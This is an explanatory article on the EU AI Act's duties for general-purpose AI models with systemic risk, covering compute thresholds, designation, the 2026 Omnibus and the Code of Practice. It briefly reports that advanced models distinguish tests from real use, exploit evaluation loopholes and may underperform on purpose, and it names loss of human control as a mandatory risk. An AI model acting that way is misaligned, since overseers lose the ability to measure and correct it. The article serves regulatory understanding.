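# General-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act: duties, enforcement, access and reach

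## What is the EU AI Act, and why does it regulate AI models separately?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages until August 2028. An EU regulation binds companies and governments directly in all 27 member states, without national parliaments first having to copy it into their own law. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the rules of its single market, and much of it works like the law on toys or medical devices, where a company must meet certain requirements to sell its product in the EU. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Act as a hybrid, mostly about product safety and standardisation but with some protection of fundamental rights.

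Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning working software that takes an input and produces predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. The Act sorts these systems by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine illegal uses, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and apps that "undress" people in photographs. High-risk uses are legal but carry most of the Act's detailed requirements. They include marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Lighter transparency rules require chatbot makers to ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and require deepfakes to be labelled. The Act imposes no specific duties on other systems.

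### One model inside many products

The Act sorts AI systems into risk categories by their use. Gstrein and colleagues find the models behind products like ChatGPT hard to fit into any of these categories because those models have no recognisable use.

A large language model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted so the model can turn a question into an answer. Adding a chat window makes it a chatbot, which is subject to the Act's transparency rules. A recruitment company can connect the same model to software that ranks applicants, and the Act classes that product as high-risk. Another firm can use the model to tidy up meeting minutes and have almost no duties under the Act. A fault introduced during training, such as a tendency to rank people with foreign names lower, can appear in all of these products. The recruitment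 company did not train the model and may have no way to find the cause.

The Act therefore distinguishes models from systems. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that general-purpose models are the only models the Act covers in their own right. A model that does a single job, such as finding tumours in brain scans, is covered only as part of a system.

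The Act does not define the general term "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats this kind of gap as a practical problem, because the Act gives some duties to makers of models and others to makers of systems. For example, if a developer sells access to a model with a safety filter and a search tool attached, it is not obvious whether the filter and the tool are part of the model.

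The *provider* of a model is the company or other body that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. *Placing on the market* means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or for free. A provider can do this by offering a download, by opening an API (a connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model), or by building the model into its own commercial product. A company that integrates a model into an AI system, like the recruitment company in the example, is a *downstream provider*. The European Commission applies the rules to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters, so the rules cover the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the French company Mistral.

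The Act regulates the makers of AI models partly because downstream companies need information from them. These companies have duties of their own, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they cannot fulfil them without information about what a model can and cannot do. The chapter on models is an exception within the Act. The rest of the law regulates systems, according to whether they are prohibited, high-risk or low-risk, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP observed in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024).

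### How models entered the bill, and why there are two tiers

The separate rules for AI models were a late addition. The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, dealt with AI systems and their uses. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. The Council of the EU, where the ministers of the member states sit, adopted its position on the bill on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, according to the dates in European Sources Online. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and Gstrein and colleagues regard its text as the first version to take full account of general-purpose AI. It defined "foundation models", then the term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, described the aim as a "holistic value chain" approach. Testing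 and documentation would begin during a model's development, so that problems such as language bias would be found early, whatever the model's eventual uses.

Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated a common text in the autumn of 2023. Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, worked on a graduated scheme with stricter requirements for more powerful models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the talks made early progress, but in November Germany, France and Italy reversed course under pressure from their domestic AI companies and rejected comprehensive regulation of these models.

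In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Their main objection was that the risks lie in the application of AI systems and not in the technology (summarised in Digital Watch, *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). They therefore wanted the law to regulate systems and their uses. Developers of foundation models would publish technical data sheets covering intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines (Agence Europe, *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*). There would be no sanctions at first (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023).

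The objection is reasonable for many of the harms the Act addresses elsewhere. Whether a language model treats a job applicant unfairly depends a good deal on what the recruiter asks it and how thoroughly anyone checks the answer. The objection is much weaker for a model that can help users break into computer networks or make a weapon, because the danger comes from the capability itself, which someone can exploit without a downstream company first building a special product. The proposal to start without sanctions was also hard to reconcile with the word "mandatory". In a letter of 28 November, AI experts told the German government that an Act without foundation models would be regarded as a historic failure.

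The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers and, in Taylor Wessing's assessment, weakened the regulation overall. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a session of about 36 hours. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council did so in May.

Under the final text, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, inform downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, although providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. Article 3 ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the leading general-purpose models. The risk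 must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it affects health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through the chain of products that use the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The tiers address part of the three governments' complaint, since the heavier duties don't apply to most developers. Their idea of a code of conduct also survives in the voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. But the duties themselves are law, and the Commission can fine a provider that breaks them.

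### The institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act and has exclusive responsibility for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office is the Commission department that does this work, and under Article 3 any reference to the Office means the Commission. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states, and the Commission must take the Board's opinion into account when it assesses a code of practice. The Scientific Panel can formally alert the AI Office to a model that may pose systemic risk. It has 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Advisory Forum lets business and civil society give their views. It elected one co-chair from each group in November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). ENISA, the EU's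 cybersecurity agency, helps to defend networks and has no part in enforcing the AI Act.

### The timetable and the 2026 Omnibus

The duties on models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Act's general starting date. Lawmakers brought them forward because the technology was advancing and spreading quickly, as Radel-Cormann (2025) explains in *Early application of the AI Act*. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce them. The AI Office spent that year collecting information from providers and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It also promised leniency to companies that had signed the Code of Practice but had not yet carried out all their commitments. The Commission gained enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, on 2 August 2026.

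A provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has longer to comply, generally until 2 August 2027. A company can therefore have one model that the AI Office may already investigate and another, still on sale, for which it does not yet have to meet the duties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to assess each model separately and record their reasoning.

In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were behind schedule. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and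 those for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules to August 2028. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
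| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

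The Omnibus changed very little for general-purpose models. It did not amend the articles that define systemic risk, set providers' duties and give the Commission its powers over models, or change when they apply. The one notable amendment is that the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The European Parliament and Council justified this by citing the codes' "limited legal effect", because following a code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

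The reform, however, gave the AI Office much more to do. It is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and of AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office therefore supervises both OpenAI's chatbot and the model inside it, while a national authority still supervises the recruitment company that builds on the same model. The Office's remit has exceptions, including for critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. The Office also gained the power to inspect a company's premises in the EU for the systems it supervises.

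A new paragraph in the Act entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for this work but sets no budget or staff numbers. The EU's ordinary budget procedure determines the amount.

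## Which models does the Act treat as posing systemic risk?

The Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread through the products built on a model. Harm that has not yet happened counts if it is reasonably foreseeable.

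Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities relative to those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this threshold will rise as models improve. A model that led the field in 2023 would probably fall below it today, even if it can still do everything that caused concern then. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

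### How a model gets the label

Only a general-purpose model can be treated as posing systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Narrow models are an exception. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

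Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after the Scientific Panel sends it a formal warning, called a qualified alert.

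For such a decision the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as a named example;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
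- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 business users in the EU have registered;
- the number of registered end users.

A modest model with a very large user base could therefore qualify in principle. The Commission has paid for outside research on how this might work, including *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

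### Estimating the computation

Most of the time the 10^25 line settles the matter, so developers need a way to estimate where their model stands. For large language models of the "dense" kind, in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text, the Commission accepts a standard approximation:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token during training. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters.

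For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, more than three times the Act's threshold of 10^25. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on about the same amount of text would take about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

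Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

Providers may estimate training compute using any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure is slightly over the 10^25 threshold. This margin leaves some room to dispute whether a model near the threshold exceeds it, but it hardly matters for the largest models.

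The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning (further training on more specific data) | Safety testing and other evaluations |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
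| Training existing models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Training a "parent" model for distillation (teaching a new model from another model's outputs) |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Experiments that contribute only by teaching researchers something |

The computation used to generate synthetic data counts even for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

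### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model reaches the computation threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main training run starts. A notification can therefore be due before there is a finished model to test. It must give the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

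The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and might submit benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, it must show the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The provider has to fulfil the heavier duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

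The Commission will not accept a model's safeguards as grounds for an exception. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, so an advanced model with near-perfect guardrails might not pose it. Article 52 gives them some support, since it allows an exception for a model that poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". But the Commission's reading is more workable, because a provider exempted for its good safeguards would no longer have to keep checking that they worked.

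A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate the model. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the legal test. If the Commission designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the duties apply from the moment the Commission informs the provider. That provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

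### When someone else modifies the model

The Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model, for example by fine-tuning it, as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For the 405-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original computation is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens uses about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or one fifteen-thousandth of the original computation.

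If a company can neither find out nor estimate how much computation it took to train the original model, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose model.

A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a model without systemic risk has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of assessing and reducing risk. The Commission reasons that the first developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change. It acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

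Fine-tuning can improve a model with much less than a third of its original computation, the Commission's indicative figure for a significant change. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement in a language model's performance once it reaches 14.4% of the original computation, though the improvement is small, at about 2%. Narrow skills are a bigger problem for the rule. The paper gives the example of Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned for mathematics, whose scores rose substantially with less than a tenth of the original computation. Someone could presumably strengthen a dangerous skill with similarly little computation. The Commission can look beyond the one-third figure, but a company that relies on it has no reason to notify the Commission.

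The rule also seems to leave a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the modified model to be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. But the first company's own model is below the threshold, and the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so by the Commission's indicator it is not a provider and has nothing to notify.

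### How many models are above the line?

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026 there is no public sign of such a list, or of any decision designating a model below the threshold.

The best available count is an unofficial one by Epoch AI, which has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it thinks are below that threshold but cannot rule out. The 33 include OpenAI's GPT-4 and the French company Mistral's Mistral Large 2, both at about 2.1 × 10^25, and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The list stops in mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. It also covers models worldwide, including some that may never have reached the EU market.

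Many of these figures are rough because leading developers often do not disclose how much computation they use. In some cases Epoch AI inferred it from a model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's computation, which would put the model at 8.4 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Epoch AI lists it at 10^25 because it outperformed its predecessor, which had used 10^25. The AI Office can ask developers for the figure, but outsiders generally have to estimate it.

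*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that the number of models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP will grow to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the Omnibus amendments of July 2026. The article requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and lets it add benchmarks and other indicators. As groundwork, the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six expert reports on classifying models, one of them on training-compute thresholds.

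### Is computation a good measure?

A threshold of this kind depends on *scaling laws*, the observation that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computation to train them. Pistillo and Villalobos examine techniques that weaken this connection, two of which matter a good deal for the EU's rules.

One is distillation, in which a new model is trained on the output of an existing "parent" model. They estimate that this can cut the computation needed for the new model by up to a factor of ten, and they recommended that the EU take the saving into account. The Commission's guidelines, published later the same year, leave out the computation used to train the parent. For example, a parent with a trillion parameters might take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens of text. If a developer then trains a model with 30 billion parameters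 on ten trillion tokens, including that text, the training takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the 10^25 threshold, although its parent is at twelve times the threshold. The Commission's broad view of a model's life cycle might extend the duties that apply to the parent to a company's own distilled versions, but not to versions distilled by another company.

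The other technique is to use more computation when the model answers a question. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before replying. The computation used to train a model to reason counts towards the threshold, but the computation used for each answer does not. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual on answers can typically make up for about 100 times less computation in training, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26, within certain limits. The user has to pay for the extra computation with every answer, which makes this a poor way to serve millions of customers. The expense matters much less to someone who needs only a few very good answers, for instance to find a flaw in a bank's software.

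Cheaper chips let more companies cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold with models that are nowhere near the most advanced. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because developers can reach a given level of capability with less computation and so stay below the threshold. If the computation needed halved every year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.3 × 10^24 after three years.

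It is therefore unclear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. A higher threshold would fit the legal definition, which concerns only the most advanced models, and would spare the AI Office from supervising hundreds of less advanced ones. A lower threshold would cover efficient models with the capabilities that worried lawmakers in 2023. But many of those models would no longer rank among the most advanced, so their providers could contest the label with some success. The definition is as much a problem as the threshold, because a model that is capable enough to help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models come out.

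### The case for keeping the threshold

The European Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for capability but still considers it the most suitable one at present. It combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single number, which providers can estimate fairly easily before training starts. Benchmarks require a model to test, and developers and regulators would first have to agree on which benchmarks matter and how to run them.

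The threshold also spares small companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic has indicated that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A university group or a start-up with a few staff is unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident. Hacker and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the Act, accept that regulators may reasonably want a clear rule that protects small firms and concentrates enforcement on the most likely sources of risk.

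The Act allows the threshold to be corrected in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute can argue that the model is not capable enough to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The second correction is less reliable because providers have a reason to contest heavier duties but none to volunteer for them, so the AI Office or the Scientific Panel must notice the model and gather the evidence. A simple threshold is defensible if the Commission is prepared to designate models below it, but there is no public evidence yet that it has done so.

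### Should the Commission designate ESM3?

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) proposes ESM3, a family of biology models from the company EvolutionaryScale, as a candidate. A user supplies some information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which makes it possible to design new proteins. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. Versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's API, which has safety filters.

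Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They want its provider to be required to assess and reduce this danger, for example by restricting access. But the Act can treat a model as posing systemic risk only if it is general-purpose, and the Commission's rule of thumb requires such a model to generate language, images or video, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The Commission also lists models of "physical systems" among its examples of narrow models outside the rules.

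The Act itself does not say whether "significant generality" can exist within a single field such as protein biology. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should normally count as general. Recital 110 lists chemical and biological risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which would be odd if lawmakers had meant to exclude every model that works with them. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Commission could already designate ESM3 by reading "generality" more broadly, and should preferably revise its guidelines as well. They also suggest amending the Act so that a dangerous model could qualify without being general-purpose.

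The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training computation of the smallest version, which would put it well above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. But the standard formula, applied to the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens the paper reports, gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. The larger figure appears to belong to the 98-billion-parameter version, which is already behind safety filters. If so, that version has the better claim to be general-purpose, and the smallest version fails the Commission's test on computation as well as on language. The smallest version is the paper's main concern because it is free and anyone can run it.

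The evidence of danger is also thin. Qureshi and colleagues describe their ratings of the seven steps as subjective and have not tested them by experiment. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Their legal point is stronger. A biology model could become very dangerous without resembling a chatbot, and the Commission's present guidelines would lead its developer to conclude that the rules do not apply. Stretching "general-purpose" to cover such a model would invite the same argument about weather models, which also do many things within one field. Amending the Act would take longer, but it would address the danger directly and avoid a dispute over how general a protein model is.

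### Risks that the definition leaves out

Hacker and colleagues object to the Act's concept of systemic risk itself. The term comes from finance, where it refers to the breakdown of a whole system rather than the failure of one part. In the 1930s, for example, local bank failures set off others across the financial system. Systemic risk in this sense depends on how the parts are connected, whereas the Act attributes it to the capabilities of individual models.

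They give several examples of risks that this can miss, none of which requires an unusually advanced model. Financial firms might use different models trained on similar data, which all react to a shock in the same way and make it worse. A bias in one popular model could affect hiring and lending decisions at many companies at once. Models might also produce so much false information that institutions can no longer function properly.

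Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Act and the guidelines support reading this to mean that the risk is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. A serious risk that is about the same in old and new models would then fall outside the definition. They would prefer a broader reading, under which it is enough for the most advanced models to have the relevant capability. Even ordinary text generation could then qualify, and with it discrimination and false information. A stricter reading, under which an entire category of risk had to be new, would exclude almost everything, because older models can already help with cyberattacks or disinformation to some extent.

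They also criticise the requirement that a systemic risk have an impact on the EU market, because discrimination violates people's rights whether or not it measurably affects trade. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has no such requirement. It imposes systemic-risk duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is.

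Other parts of the AI Act cover some of these harms. Hacker and colleagues mention older image models that "undress" people, a use that the Act has prohibited since 2 December 2026. Recruitment software will have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027. But these rules apply to one product at a time, and a regulator that checks each recruitment tool separately could miss a bias that they all share. The Code of Practice does not reliably fill this gap, because discrimination is not among the four risks it specifically requires providers to address.

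Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk broadly and state separately which providers must carry out the heavier duties, so that those duties do not apply to every model that could cause such harm. Lawmakers could then keep a computation threshold, or choose one based on capability or company size, to decide where to concentrate supervision. The law would no longer imply that only the most advanced models can pose systemic risk.

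## What must the maker of such a model do?

The maker of a model with systemic risk has the same ordinary duties as other providers. It must document the model, give information to downstream companies, have a copyright policy and summarise the training content. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, it must give its documentation of training and testing to the AI Office or national authorities if they request it. Its copyright policy must include a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs. An open-source licence does not exempt the maker from these duties.

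*Article 55* adds four more duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
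- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain. Samwald, Bengio and other experts (2025) tried to fill this gap in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose 40-page chapter on safety and security turns the duties into ten commitments. A company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

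### Writing the Framework

Suppose a company called Alder is about to train a language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold for systemic risk. It has signed the Code and hopes to release the model in six months.

Alder must first write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and manage systemic risk. It must formally approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy. Because the notification is due early, the Office should have the Framework before Alder finishes the model.

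The Framework describes the risk levels Alder distinguishes, the safeguards it would need at each level, and who in the company is responsible. It also lists the points during development at which Alder will run quick tests, for instance each time the training computation doubles. Alder must forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any has reached so far. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead.

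METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It takes the perspective of a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the Code, but also on SB-53, California's law on advanced AI.

Once the model is on the market, Alder has to review the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if something like a serious incident casts doubt on it. The review covers whether the rules are still adequate and whether Alder has followed them. Alder must give the reasons for every update in a changelog.

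### Identifying the risks

Alder must assess four risks whatever it thinks of their likelihood. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls them a mandatory floor. Samwald and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model makes attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials much easier to cause, or much more harmful.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
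- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Alder also has to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and concentration of power. But Alder itself decides which of these meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, so it could leave out discrimination if it concludes its model is no more biased than older ones.

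Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension over this division during the drafting, between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who wanted equal attention for fundamental rights. Violations of rights may be more likely now, but including them would have made providers' costs harder to predict. After the final version came out, several members of the European Parliament complained of weaker provisions on risk assessment and last-minute cuts to public transparency, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

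The four compulsory risks do, however, limit what a company can leave out. The Canadian company Cohere excluded nuclear risks and autonomous AI from its own published framework, partly because it considered the research on them immature. A company that follows the Code for a model with systemic risk cannot exclude either.

### Testing and estimating

Alder next writes scenarios for each risk. For cyber offence, one might be that a gang of five criminals uses the model to break into a hospital's network and encrypt patient records. Alder collects information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and the capabilities of competing models. It then tests the model, works out how the harm could occur step by step, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.

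The rules on testing are among the most detailed in the chapter. Testers must use the best available techniques to bring out what the model can do, because a poor result may only mean that they wrote poor instructions. At a minimum, they have to match the skills of the attackers in the scenario and give the model the tools it would have in real use. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since if a model refuses to attack a network, they learn little about what it could do once someone got around the refusal. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods. Alder must normally bring in independent outside evaluators as well.

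Suppose the testers build 50 practice networks and the model, without its safeguards, breaks into 12 (24%). The model can do at least that well, but it might be capable of more. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The Code requires methods that minimise the risk of a model deliberately underperforming, but lets the provider choose them.

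Alder's final estimate can give a probability and an amount of damage in euros, or it can rate the risk as "moderate" without any numbers. Two companies could use the same word for very different levels of danger.

### How Alder sets its own limit

Each provider sets its own acceptable level of risk, since neither the Act nor the Code fixes one. It does this using *systemic risk tiers*, levels of risk that it defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Alder needs tiers for all four compulsory risks, but can use other criteria for the risks it has added itself if tiers do not suit them. Its tiers for cyber offence might look like this.

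| Tier | What the model can do in tests | What Alder must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break into fewer than 30% of the practice networks | Train the model to refuse attacks; monitor accounts |
| 2 | Break into 30% or more | Also filter requests about hacking; give full access only to vetted security firms |
| 3 | Break into well-defended corporate networks without human help | Withhold the model until stronger safeguards have passed tests |

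Alder must add a *safety margin* to allow for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If its past tests underestimated what models could eventually do by up to ten percentage points, Alder might start tier 2 at 20% instead of 30%. The model, which scored 24%, would then fall in tier 2 instead of tier 1 and need the stronger safeguards.

Alder chose the 30% figure itself. If it had chosen 60%, the model would be in tier 1 even with the safety margin, and Alder could release it with fewer safeguards.

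Several rules limit this freedom. Alder must justify in its Framework how its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The Framework as a whole must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept. The AI Office can compare Alder's tiers with those of other companies. If Alder raises the figure after seeing the test results, it must explain why in the changelog. Following the Code does not prove compliance with the Act, so the Commission could still argue that Alder has failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

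All of this gives the AI Office grounds to question Alder's figure, but the Office has no figure of its own to enforce. An official who thinks 60% is too high has to find fault with Alder's reasoning, and Alder knows much more about the model than the official does.

### Safeguards and release

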